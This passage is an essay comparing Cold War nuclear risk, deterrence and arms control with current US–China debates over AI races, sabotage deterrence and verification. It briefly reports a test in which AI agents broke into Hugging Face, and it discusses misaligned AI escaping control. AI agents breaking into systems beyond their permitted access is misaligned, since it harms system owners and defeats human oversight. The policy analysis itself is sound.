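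The sceptics' case is stronger for 1979 and 1983 than for 1962. In both later alarms, several other people or sensors could still have caught the mistake before a launch. In October 1962, junior officers had nuclear weapons, poor communications and reason to think fighting had begun. Kennedy and Khrushchev were cautious, as Mueller would expect, but they did not control everything their forces did. Soviet officers in Cuba ordered the U-2 shot down without Moscow's approval.

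### A reasonable range

The participants' estimates for Cuba can serve as rough limits. The low estimate starts from Bundy's 1%. If all the other dangers of the Cold War together added the same risk again, the total is about 2%, or 0.05% a year. The high estimate starts from Kennedy's even odds, converted to a 33% chance of nuclear war. If the other dangers together also carried a 33% risk, the total is about 56%, or nearly 2% a year.

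The low figure is hard to defend now that we know about the nuclear torpedoes and the battlefield weapons in Cuba. The high figure is possible, but it assumes that Kennedy correctly estimated the danger of the Cuban missile crisis during two frightening weeks, and that the rest of the Cold War combined was as dangerous as the crisis. The evidence supports an average risk of roughly 0.1% to 2% a year, or a 4% to 57% chance of nuclear war over the 42 years. Hellman's 1% a year is a reasonable guess, but so is 0.3%. Most of these estimates concern a large war between the superpowers, and the chance that someone would use at least one nuclear weapon must have been higher.

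These estimates vary too widely to settle the dispute over disarmament. An annual risk of 0.1% implies a 3% chance of war over the thirty years that McMahan considered, compared with 26% for an annual risk of 1%. A 3% chance is too low to give his argument for disarming much support. None of the studies in the table estimates how likely Soviet domination was.

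## How were both disasters avoided, and whom does that prove right?

Neither disaster happened, whatever the odds were. Western governments did not attack the Soviet Union or submit to it. They kept nuclear weapons, promised to defend their allies with them, and from 1963 signed a series of agreements with Moscow to make war less likely. The outcome proves the people who favoured this course right only if their policy caused the peace and they had good reason to expect that it would.

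### Cooperating with an enemy

The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin set out the idea behind the agreements in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They argued that enemies can share an interest in avoiding war, though most people assumed that in military matters one side's gain was the other's loss. They called "the recognition of the common interest" the essential feature of arms control. Jervis recalls in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that in the late 1950s talk of common interests with Moscow could still sound soft on Communism.

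In *The Future of Arms Control*, Schelling gave arms control three aims: to make war less likely, to limit it if it came, and to reduce the costs and risks of preparing for it. He did not think these aims had to mean fewer weapons. A country that replaced ten exposed bombers with twenty hidden missiles would have more weapons but less reason to fear a surprise attack.

Schelling and Halperin worried most about weapons that gave an advantage to whoever struck first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country would lose 50 million people if it struck first and 100 million if its enemy did. If the chance that the enemy is about to attack is 50%, waiting also leads to 50 million expected deaths, so at any higher chance, striking first leads to fewer. A government that wanted peace might therefore start a war in a crisis, and an enemy who saw it preparing would have the same reason to strike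 first. If enough of the enemy's weapons could survive an attack, the country might lose 95 million people even if it struck first, and striking first would reduce expected deaths only if the chance of an enemy attack were above 95%.

On this reasoning, each side should want the other's weapons to be safe. Jervis notes that early writers on arms control rarely said so outright, but McNamara did. In 1967 he advised the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the Soviet Union should acquire a second-strike capability like America's (Lebow and Stein, *Deterrence and the Cold War*, 1995).

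The calculation assumes that if nobody attacks, nothing is lost. Jervis objects that governments also consider how they will fare in peacetime. In the first example, if a government thought continued peace would be as bad for it as losing 20 million people, it would strike first once p reached about 38%, instead of 50%. Protecting the weapons does not remove that motive for striking first.

### The parts of the system

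The United States began sending missile submarines on patrol in 1960 and soon afterwards put missiles in underground silos. By the late 1960s the Soviet Union could also retaliate after an attack. Unlike the missiles in submarines and silos, the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey had stood in the open, where a Soviet attack could easily destroy them, so they were useful mainly for firing first. Pool (1961), in *On Escalation and Deterrence*, observed that writers at the time treated such weapons as "the villains of the piece".

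Missile defences could make striking first attractive again, because a defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived a first strike. Soviet officials found this argument bizarre (Gavin 2026, *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*), but in 1972 both governments agreed to limit their defences.

Other measures dealt with accidents and misunderstandings. During the Cuban crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The hotline of 1963, a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, let leaders send text quickly. They first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. In 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that an officer, an ally or a thief could not set one off without a code. American missile submarines had no such locks during the Cold War, and locks could not stop a president from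 ordering a launch because he believed a false warning.

The other agreements depended on verification:

| Agreement | What it limited | Main means of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Air samples, satellites and other sensors |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons to more countries | International inspectors at civilian nuclear plants |
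| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences, to two sites each and later one | Satellites |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | All land-based missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Inspectors at bases and factories |
| START I, 1991 | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | Satellites and inspectors |

Satellites let each side check the other's weapons without inspectors, avoiding the dispute over inspection that had helped defeat the Baruch Plan. In a 1972 agreement, both governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from them. Satellites could show silos and submarines but not how many warheads a missile carried, so the agreement limited launchers but not warheads, and both sides continued to fit missiles with several warheads each.

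Putting several warheads on each missile made striking first more attractive. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires everything destroys 500 silos and has no missiles left, while the victim still has 500. If each missile carries ten, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800. Submarines would still have survived to retaliate, but SALT I had left both sides free to add warheads, which made silo missiles less likely to survive a first strike and so weakened one of the protections the agreement was supposed to support.

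### How much did the agreements achieve?

The worst crises were over before most of these agreements existed. Gavin gives more credit to a political settlement that took shape in 1963. The United States committed to keeping West Germany from getting its own nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union dropped its demands on West Berlin. Relations improved while America still had overwhelming nuclear superiority, and they got worse after the treaties of 1972, when the two sides were roughly equal. Gavin doesn't blame the treaties for the decline, but the order of events makes it hard to credit them with the earlier improvement.

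American leaders never fully accepted mutual vulnerability either. Nixon signed the 1972 treaties but wanted superiority. In the following years, the United States bought more accurate missiles that could threaten Soviet silos. According to Njolstad, advocates of parity prevailed in Washington for only about a decade after the Cuban crisis.

Schelling wanted both to make nuclear war unlikely and to exploit the fear of it. In July 1961 Kennedy read a paper in which Schelling proposed that, if fighting broke out over Berlin, the United States should use a few nuclear weapons to frighten Soviet leaders into backing down. McGeorge Bundy noted that the paper made a "deep impression". Paul Nitze later objected that if the United States used three weapons, the Soviet Union might use six and the United States then twelve, until one side launched an all-out first strike instead.

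Gavin traces this contradiction to America's promises to its allies. As Kahn had pointed out, a threat to start a nuclear war for an ally is hard to believe, so the United States had to seem willing to use nuclear weapons first. Otherwise, West Germany might have wanted a bomb of its own. The guarantees therefore made the balance between the superpowers more dangerous, but they also helped to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but by 1991 only about nine had them or could quickly assemble one.

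Gavin and Jervis also doubt the theory behind the treaties, because modern wars have nearly always come from political conflicts. Jervis finds it hard to name a war that both sides wished to undo as soon as it began. Their evidence is less reassuring about nuclear war, since earlier governments had days or weeks to think, and a single torpedo could not have started a world war then. The settlement over Germany probably did more than any treaty to prevent crises. Locks and protected missiles made a catastrophe less likely if a crisis did occur.

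### Did nuclear weapons keep the peace?

In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the years since 1945 "the long peace". The phrase applies only to relations between the great powers, and wars in Korea and Vietnam alone killed millions of people. Gaddis thought nuclear weapons were one cause among several. He also thought that diplomacy was simpler with two dominant powers than with the many rivals of 1914, that satellites made a surprise attack harder to prepare, and that each superpower had learned to leave the other's sphere of influence alone. Waltz (1990), in *Nuclear myths and political realities*, went further and called nuclear weapons "a tremendous force for peace".

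Mueller disagreed. In the Los Angeles Times' *Dropping Out of the War System*, he pointed out that crediting the bomb with preventing a war assumes there would have been one without it. He thought both superpowers were fairly content with what they had won in 1945 and knew how destructive another world war would be even without nuclear weapons. He compared nuclear war to jumping from the fiftieth floor and conventional war to jumping from the fifth, and said that the first is more frightening but a person who is reasonably happy with life will do neither.

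Europeans remembered the First World War and still fought a second one twenty years later, which is the obvious difficulty for Mueller. He can answer that Hitler was exceptional, but then peace depends on no such leader coming to power again. The Cuban crisis offers him some support. McNamara recalled that Kennedy mainly feared a conventional war with the Soviet Union, though Lebow and Stein report that other advisers remembered fearing a nuclear one. Lebow and Stein also think neither superpower was ever dissatisfied enough with the status quo to go to war to change it.

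Their main conclusion, however, is that deterrence had two opposite effects. They separate the strategy of deterrence, meaning the threats and build-ups that governments used to restrain each other, from its reality, the knowledge that a nuclear war would ruin both countries. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles helped prompt Kennedy's build-up. That build-up, the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and American claims of superiority then helped persuade Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba. Once the crisis began, fear of war led both men to compromise.

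Lebow and Stein found that the strategy failed again in October 1973, during a war between Israel and Egypt. Washington put its forces on alert worldwide to stop Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, from sending troops to Egypt. He did not intend to send any, and the alert only angered and humiliated the Soviet leadership.

Lebow and Stein tested whether American strength restrained Moscow more generally by comparing the nuclear balance from 1947 to 1985 with a survey in which scholars and former officials ranked Soviet challenges by gravity. The most serious challenges came around 1948–52 and 1959–62, when the United States was far ahead. This counts against the belief that the Soviet Union grew bolder whenever America's lead shrank. But it doesn't show that a weaker America would have been safer, because Stalin and Khrushchev might have pushed harder against an opponent who could do them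 less harm.

In *US Nuclear Deterrence Policy and Its Problems*, Rudolf describes as speculative both the claim that deterrence kept the peace and the rival claim that the division of Europe made a war pointless. He adds that nuclear weapons do not rule out fighting. China and the Soviet Union clashed in 1969, and in 1999 India and Pakistan fought a war in Kashmir that killed more than a thousand people. The evidence from 1962 supports the view that fear of nuclear war made leaders more careful in a crisis. It supports Waltz much less, because some of the crises might never have happened without the weapons.

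### Good results and good decisions

Suppose a man bets his $300,000 house on one roll of a die. If it comes up six he loses the house, and otherwise he wins $30,000. Five times out of six he will end up richer. But the bet loses $25,000 on average (5/6 × $30,000 − 1/6 × $300,000), so it is foolish even if he wins. We should judge his decision by the odds and stakes he knew, rather than by a result he couldn't know.

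Unlike the gambler, governments didn't know the odds, so they could learn a little about the risk from the result. They also had no safe option. The gambler could have kept his house by refusing to bet, but every policy open to a Western government risked either nuclear war or Soviet domination. Even a policy with a 30% chance of war might have been the best available. To judge it, we would have to compare it with policies that nobody tried.

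Advocates of preventive war had predicted a later, two-sided war that never came. How badly this counts against them depends on how sure they were. Russell once put the chance of war at 60%. Someone who initially thought 60% and 10% equally plausible estimates should, after seeing the peace, be about 69% confident in the 10% estimate. If the two estimates were instead 95% and 10%, they should be about 95% confident in the 10% estimate. The peace is therefore strong evidence against the view that war was almost certain, but only modest evidence against Russell's estimate. The better case against preventive war is that an early war would itself have done serious harm, and that its advocates overlooked the possibility that the Soviet Union would change without one.

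Defenders of deterrence got both results they had promised. That does not show they had judged the danger correctly, because a policy with a 30% chance of war would still have ended in peace seven times out of ten. When Mueller (2018) mocks decades of warnings by observing that "both we and the weapons are still here", he is relying too much on a single outcome. The outcome also does not vindicate everything governments did in the name of deterrence. The Jupiters in Turkey and the nuclear torpedoes near Cuba added to the danger of war, and neither side needed them in order to retaliate.

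Hook was right that the West could avoid both war and surrender, but the peace cannot confirm his claim that disarmament campaigners made war more likely.

No superpower disarmed, so we can't judge the case for doing so by its results. The peace is evidence against disarmers who thought the arms race would almost certainly end in war, and against the most confident advocates of preventive war. Priestley's smaller proposal, that Britain give up its nuclear weapons, looks safer in hindsight. West Germany, Norway and other NATO countries had no nuclear weapons of their own, and the Soviet Union did not dominate any of them, though all had American protection.

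A few smaller countries have since given up nuclear weapons. South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990 and nobody took advantage, but South Africa had no nuclear-armed enemy. By 1996 Ukraine had handed over the Soviet warheads left on its territory, in return for assurances that Russia and others would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Keeping the warheads might not have prevented this, because Ukraine had never held the codes needed to fire them.

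## Who applies these debates to AI, and what do they conclude?

Since about 2023, Americans have argued over artificial intelligence in terms that often resemble the debates of the 1950s. One fear is that China will gain a lasting lead in AI and use it to dominate other countries. The other is that people will lose control of a powerful AI system, perhaps through misalignment, meaning that the system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Building AI faster than China may lower the first risk and raise the second. Some participants compare this debate with the Cold War, while others repeat Cold War arguments without mentioning the Cold War.

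### Fear of Chinese dominance

The investor Marc Andreessen compared the AI rivalry with China to the Cold War in a 2023 essay against AI regulation. He wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, and he took his strategy from Ronald Reagan's line about the Soviet Union, "we win, they lose". Andreessen dismissed the idea that AI might decide to kill people, so he saw Chinese dominance as the only disaster to avoid and was not claiming that extinction would be better than Chinese rule.

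Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took both dangers seriously in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He warned that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy. His best argument was that a lead gives a country time to be cautious. It can spend six months making its systems safe if it is two years ahead of its rival, but not if it is only two months ahead.

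Aschenbrenner also feared that a dictator with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could remove every threat that had ended earlier dictatorships. Sidney Hook had made much the same argument about permanent domination by a Soviet world government, though Aschenbrenner did not mention him. Aschenbrenner compared the government project he expected with the Manhattan Project.

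By 2025 many companies and officials were talking this way. In January, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". The administration wrote in its action plan that July that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the plan, and used the rivalry to argue for policies including faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules. Anthropic, a competitor that puts more emphasis on safety, has also argued that democracies must lead in developing AI.

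In September 2026 Trump rejected calls to slow AI development, saying that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026). In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto compares the dispute between worried AI developers and confident governments to Oppenheimer's disagreement with Truman. The comparison also fits Trump's reasoning, since Truman approved the hydrogen bomb after hearing that the Russians could build one too.

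The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), which also defends Team B, makes a fuller case against restraint. It argues that China gains whenever other countries slow down while China tries to speed up. The institute adds that governments designed arms control to count and cap weapons, whereas strength in AI depends on chips, factories, energy and talent.

The main reply is that China may not be running the race Americans imagine. Transformer points out that the Chinese government's main AI strategy aims to spread applications through the economy and never mentions superintelligence. Chinese planners compare AI with electricity and the steam engine. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* had already likened American fears of falling behind China to the missile gap in 2023.

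A published strategy is weak evidence of what a government intends, and China's five-year plan of March 2026 does promise to explore ways of developing general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which is stronger evidence of its intentions because a project to build superintelligence would need enormous data centres that satellites could see. But China could start such a project later, and Transformer warns that American talk of a race might persuade it to.

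Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He objects that people who fear a Chinese lead rarely say which capabilities matter, how large the lead would have to be, or how a slightly better model would turn into military domination.

### Fear of losing control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state the opposite case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers cannot precisely choose the aims of the AI systems they train. A superintelligence with the wrong aims would use resources that people need to live, and people could not stop it. If so, it makes no difference whether Americans or Chinese build it first. Winning the race would itself cause extinction, so racing would not be a gamble that risks extinction to avoid domination.

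Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide treaty to stop work on superintelligence. They think governments should be ready to sabotage or bomb a data centre that breaks the ban, even if its owner threatens nuclear retaliation. They take some hope from the Cold War, when leaders avoided a nuclear war that many people had expected. Their enforcement method is closer to Bertrand Russell's ultimatum of 1945–48, though they do not make the comparison.

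In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) object to a voluntary halt because armed forces want some of the capabilities it would forbid, such as hacking, and because without verification each side would suspect the other of working in secret. This objection is weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a treaty backed by force. A better reply to them is that they are too sure of catastrophe. If the first superintelligence were 10% likely to kill everyone, rather than nearly certain to, it would still matter a great deal who built it.

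Some writers on internet forums argue that if losing control is the main danger, a Chinese lead might be the lesser evil. The Communist Party tolerates no rival centre of power, so it has a strong motive to stop an AI system that escapes its control. It has also discouraged purchases of advanced American chips to protect its own chip industry, which suggests that it puts other goals ahead of fast AI progress. Critics can reply that officials in a dictatorship often hide bad news, as they did after the Chernobyl accident, and that a worried Chinese engineer could not safely warn the public. The argument sounds like "better red than dead", but Russell compared domination with extinction, while these writers ask which government is less likely to cause extinction by accident.

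Others argue that a country that seeks overwhelming power gives its rival a reason to attack. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025, breaks the case for an American race into four claims:

1. AI could give one superpower a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world.
2. It would be good for the United States to have that advantage.
3. The United States could get it soon enough to justify the cost.
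4. Trying to get it would still be the best policy after rivals had reacted.

Even someone who thought each claim 70% likely, given the ones before it, would be only 24% confident in all four. Mateusz doubts the third claim most. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to impose the governments it wanted. If the United States raced and gained only a moderate advantage over China, he expects something like the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, with no winner.

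The fourth claim depends on China, whose leaders might attack while they still could if they believed that the United States was about to become unbeatable. One forum writer asks Americans to imagine that China was months from a superintelligence that could disable the American nuclear deterrent. He suggests that Congress would demand that China stop and would threaten a nuclear strike if it refused. Russell took roughly that position in 1947, although the writer does not mention him. Supporters of the race usually answer that China will pursue superintelligence whatever America does, so holding back would only give China the lead.

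### Sabotage as a deterrent

Less than two months after Wang's advertisement about winning the AI war, the AI safety researcher Hendrycks wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Wang and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. They use Cold War history throughout. They warn that the reasoning behind "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times that. If three countries each took such a risk independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 27%.

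Hendrycks and colleagues also reject an American attempt to build superintelligence first and use it to dominate everyone else. They argue that China could see the data centres from space and would not wait for the project to succeed. They propose that each power instead threaten to sabotage any rival's AI project that might escape control or let that rival dominate the others. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each side could destroy the other.

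A government carrying out the threat would begin with spying and then secretly corrupt the rival's training data or software. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on the cooling or power supply of the rival's data centre and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat is credible because large data centres are hard to protect. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as an ordinary one, and spies and hackers could still get in.

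They cite Russell as an example of how far fear of a rising rival can drive people, and write that he proposed preventive nuclear strikes. In public, he proposed only a conditional threat of war. They do not present his ultimatum as a model, but it resembles their own plan:

| | Russell's ultimatum | Threat of AI sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the threat | The West, while only it has the bomb | Any major power, against any other |
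| What it demands | Membership of an international authority that controls weapons | An end to projects that could dominate others or escape control |
| What happens on refusal | Atomic war | Hacking at first, and bombing of data centres if that fails |
| How the other side could respond | Conquest of Western Europe | Sabotage in return, or nuclear war |

Under MAIM, unlike under nuclear deterrence, a government threatens to act before its rival has attacked anyone. That is closer to preventive war, and Hendrycks and colleagues call the sabotage "preventive". But corrupting a training run might kill nobody, while Russell's war would have killed millions. Rivals also threaten each other under MAIM, so it would not leave one side in charge of the world.

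Like Russell's ultimatum, MAIM requires the side that makes the threat to judge its rival correctly. A rival might refuse to back down, as Stalin probably would have. An attacker might also miss the important target, as American bombers could have in China in 1964. Training runs sometimes fail for ordinary reasons, which makes sabotage easier to hide but could also lead a government to blame its rival for a fault of its own.

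As safeguards, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments should agree on what each kind of attack means, allow inspections and build data centres far from cities. Governments would also promise not to fortify the data centres, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) accepts that mutual threats of sabotage may arise by default, but prefers an international agreement to halt dangerous AI development.

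### Slowing down together

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to make their models more capable at a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors. The second was that during a test in July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

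Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company lets independent evaluators work inside it, with access like that of its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help from their governments where the law now makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

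He argued that slowing down would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show researchers what dangerous behaviour looked like, but that an extra year or two would be much more useful now.

Amodei himself compares his plan with the Cold War. Falcucci's *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* notes that Amodei refers to the talks that led to the SALT agreements. His first step also resembles the small concessions in Charles Osgood's method, and OpenAI soon matched it by promising to admit evaluators too. But Osgood was writing about hostile governments, and an exchange of concessions between two American companies does not show how China would respond.

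Critics objected to the plan for different reasons. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that competition between companies was dangerous but did not trust them to regulate themselves, especially one that was leading the race and preparing to go public. Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators partly answers Karpf's objection, although his company would be admitting them voluntarily.

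The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony", according to Alberto. The accusation had some basis, because Amodei wanted to slow down without giving up the American lead. Gromyko objected similarly to the Baruch Plan, which let the Americans keep their bombs at first. Falcucci thinks China is unlikely to negotiate with people who describe it as a grave danger, and suggests starting from what both countries stand to lose.

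Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to use "the threat of throttling" to obtain a mutual deal. Like Russell, he would combine an offer with a threat, but the penalty for refusal would be far milder than war.

### The US–China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November their presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, as Bill Bishop recalls in *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*. Before new talks in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two governments to discuss loss of control over AI and ways to moderate the speed of its development.

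The United States and China agreed to something more modest at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither announcement mentions slowing down. The article's headline likens the channel to the nuclear hotline.

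Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the governments to warn each other about accidents, such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, but not to agree on wider rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September agreement might already be close to the limit of what the relationship would allow. He said China was behind, but still close enough to believe it could catch up.

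In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two countries to share methods of testing advanced models before release, the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Bessent had earlier written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. Meanwhile, the United States was tightening restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a Hindustan Times column, cites reports that the restrictions were already slowing Chinese progress, and finds little evidence so far that China wants to manage AI jointly.

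## Where does the comparison with AI fail?

Scholars often use nuclear history to think about AI, and critics often reply that the two technologies are too different. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She argues that differences can be useful because they can explain why a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI. Some differences strengthen the case for developing AI quickly, while others strengthen the case for restraint.

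### Winning might not avert the disaster

A nuclear weapon does harm when someone uses it, but a misaligned AI system could harm the people who built it even if nobody meant to use it as a weapon. The United States might therefore win the AI race and prevent Chinese domination, yet still face a catastrophe.

Mateusz quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who called the contest over AI "not an arms race but a suicide race". Mateusz adds that an AI system might be able to wreck civilisation without being reliable enough to give one country power over another. In that case, the winner would have taken the risk without gaining that power.

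The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. It argues that ignoring the risk is rational because everyone shares the risk, while only the winner gets the benefits. This argument is overstated, because a government that would perish with everyone else has strong reason to weigh the risk.

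In Russell's game of Chicken, a driver who knew that the other would swerve always gained by holding firm, but a country that knew its rival would stop building advanced AI would do better to stop too if the risk of catastrophe were high enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that being the only country with advanced AI is worth 20, coming second is worth −50, a catastrophe is worth −100, and both countries get 0 if both stop. If China stops, and p is the chance that building the system causes a catastrophe, racing on is worth 20(1 − p) − 100p to the United States, which is below zero once p is above about 17%. But if China races anyway, the catastrophe may happen whatever Americans do, and stopping only guarantees that they come second.

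The risk to the developer therefore gives rivals a strong reason to stop together, but a weaker reason to stop alone. Hatz also describes a mathematical model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. If the model is right, a slowdown that let China catch up could undo some of the safety it was meant to provide.

### Nothing to retaliate with

The threat of retaliation can deter a government, but it could not prevent accidents like the false alarms of 1979 and 1983. It would be similarly ineffective against an AI system that escapes control, because the developer would not want the harm and nobody knows what threat would deter the system itself. The only remedy would be to prevent the escape, which favours restraint in developing AI.

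AI gives governments no clear equivalent of a second strike. A country with missile submarines could retaliate against a nuclear attack no matter how far ahead the attacker was. A country a year behind in AI has no similar way to offset the leader's advantage, and the Lowy Institute concludes that each side has a reason to launch an unfinished system first. But the United States and China both already have nuclear weapons. The leader in AI would still have to fear the other side's weapons unless its AI systems could find or disable that side's submarines and mobile missiles. Until they can, coming second in AI is less dangerous than the Lowy Institute suggests.

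AI could also make threats more believable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a country might use it to commit irrevocably to retaliating, even if retaliation would hurt the country too. That would solve Kahn's problem of how to make a threat credible, but it would also leave no role for officers like Petrov, who can decide that a warning is false.

### Restraint costs more

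The superpowers gave up very little of civilian value when they stopped testing bombs in the atmosphere in 1963. But AI models that can attack a computer network can also write software or help with medical research. Hatz finds that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole because the technology has so many uses.

Businesses already depend on AI. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a San Francisco start-up, Polsia, that was spending $1 million a month on AI until it moved most of its work to a Chinese model and cut the bill to $100,000. If a government restricted such models, its voters could see the costs but not the benefit of preventing a catastrophe.

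This is a real argument for speed, but a slowdown would only postpone most of the benefits, and companies could keep using their existing models. People who die waiting for a treatment, however, would never receive it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that the strategic value of AI is continuous, while a country either has the bomb or does not. A country whose AI is delayed by a few months would therefore usually lose only a few months' worth of power, much less than a country gives up by having no bomb.

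### Could a lead become permanent?

The Soviet threat faded largely because people inside the system changed it. AI might let a regime do without such people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that human supporters can lose their loyalty, but a regime could save a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its AI workforce with copies of it. It could also search vast amounts of data for dissenters. A world government with these tools and no rival states might last for an extremely long time. Hook feared something similar from a Soviet world government, but Soviet leaders would still have needed human soldiers and police, who might have refused an order.

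*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts the opposite, that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure. It argues that police cannot intimidate a program, that such systems may develop in ways their owners did not expect, and that automation may leave many citizens out of work and angry. The two predictions cannot both be right about the same system. A dictator can rely on AI forever only if its developers have learned to control it. The more likely people are to lose control of AI, the less likely it is that any government could use it to rule permanently, so someone who thinks both outcomes very likely is probably counting some of the same futures twice.

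An American lead would not remove the danger of permanent domination either. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems under different kinds of government and found that the features that help authoritarian rule, such as centralised personal data and gaps in oversight, do not vary consistently with the type of regime. Mateusz warns that a race could concentrate power in a small group of American officials and developers. Americans could resist through courts and elections, which Chinese citizens mostly lack, but nobody knows how well those would work against a group with a decisive lead in AI.

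Sceptics reply that no lead will last long enough. In a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, the technology analyst Dan Wang argues that if American companies built superintelligence, Chinese ones would probably follow closely. Unless the advantage was decisive immediately, the United States might lose its monopoly, as it did with the bomb.

The record so far supports him. According to the research institute Epoch AI, every leading model since 2023 has been American, but Chinese models have trailed by only seven months on average, and never by more than 14. In spring 2026, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, estimated that V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about eight months behind. Dangerous abilities have spread too. NIST (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, completed a simulated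 attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released models had done so before, and the best of them succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten.

Chinese AI companies stay close to their American rivals partly by learning from their models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from an estimate that leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, which alone should put them about 13 months ahead. Chinese companies make up roughly half of that gap through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that tighter chip rules and new defences against distillation could widen the gap to nine months.

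Seven or nine months is short compared with the four years of the atomic monopoly. But the United States needed most of those years to build its first few hundred bombs, whereas a company can run thousands of copies of a finished model at once. The lag also dates from a time when people still led most AI research. If AI systems improve themselves much faster than people can improve them, a lead of seven months could become far more valuable, and Wang's comparison would no longer hold.

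### Counting chips instead of missiles

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. For example, satellites could count missile silos, and inspectors could count warheads. No equivalent method can yet show that an AI system will not do harm. Researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

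Recent work on verification therefore concentrates on chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets inspectors three tasks:

1. They find the computers used for AI.
2. They check that known computers are not carrying out a large training run, the long calculation that produces a new model.
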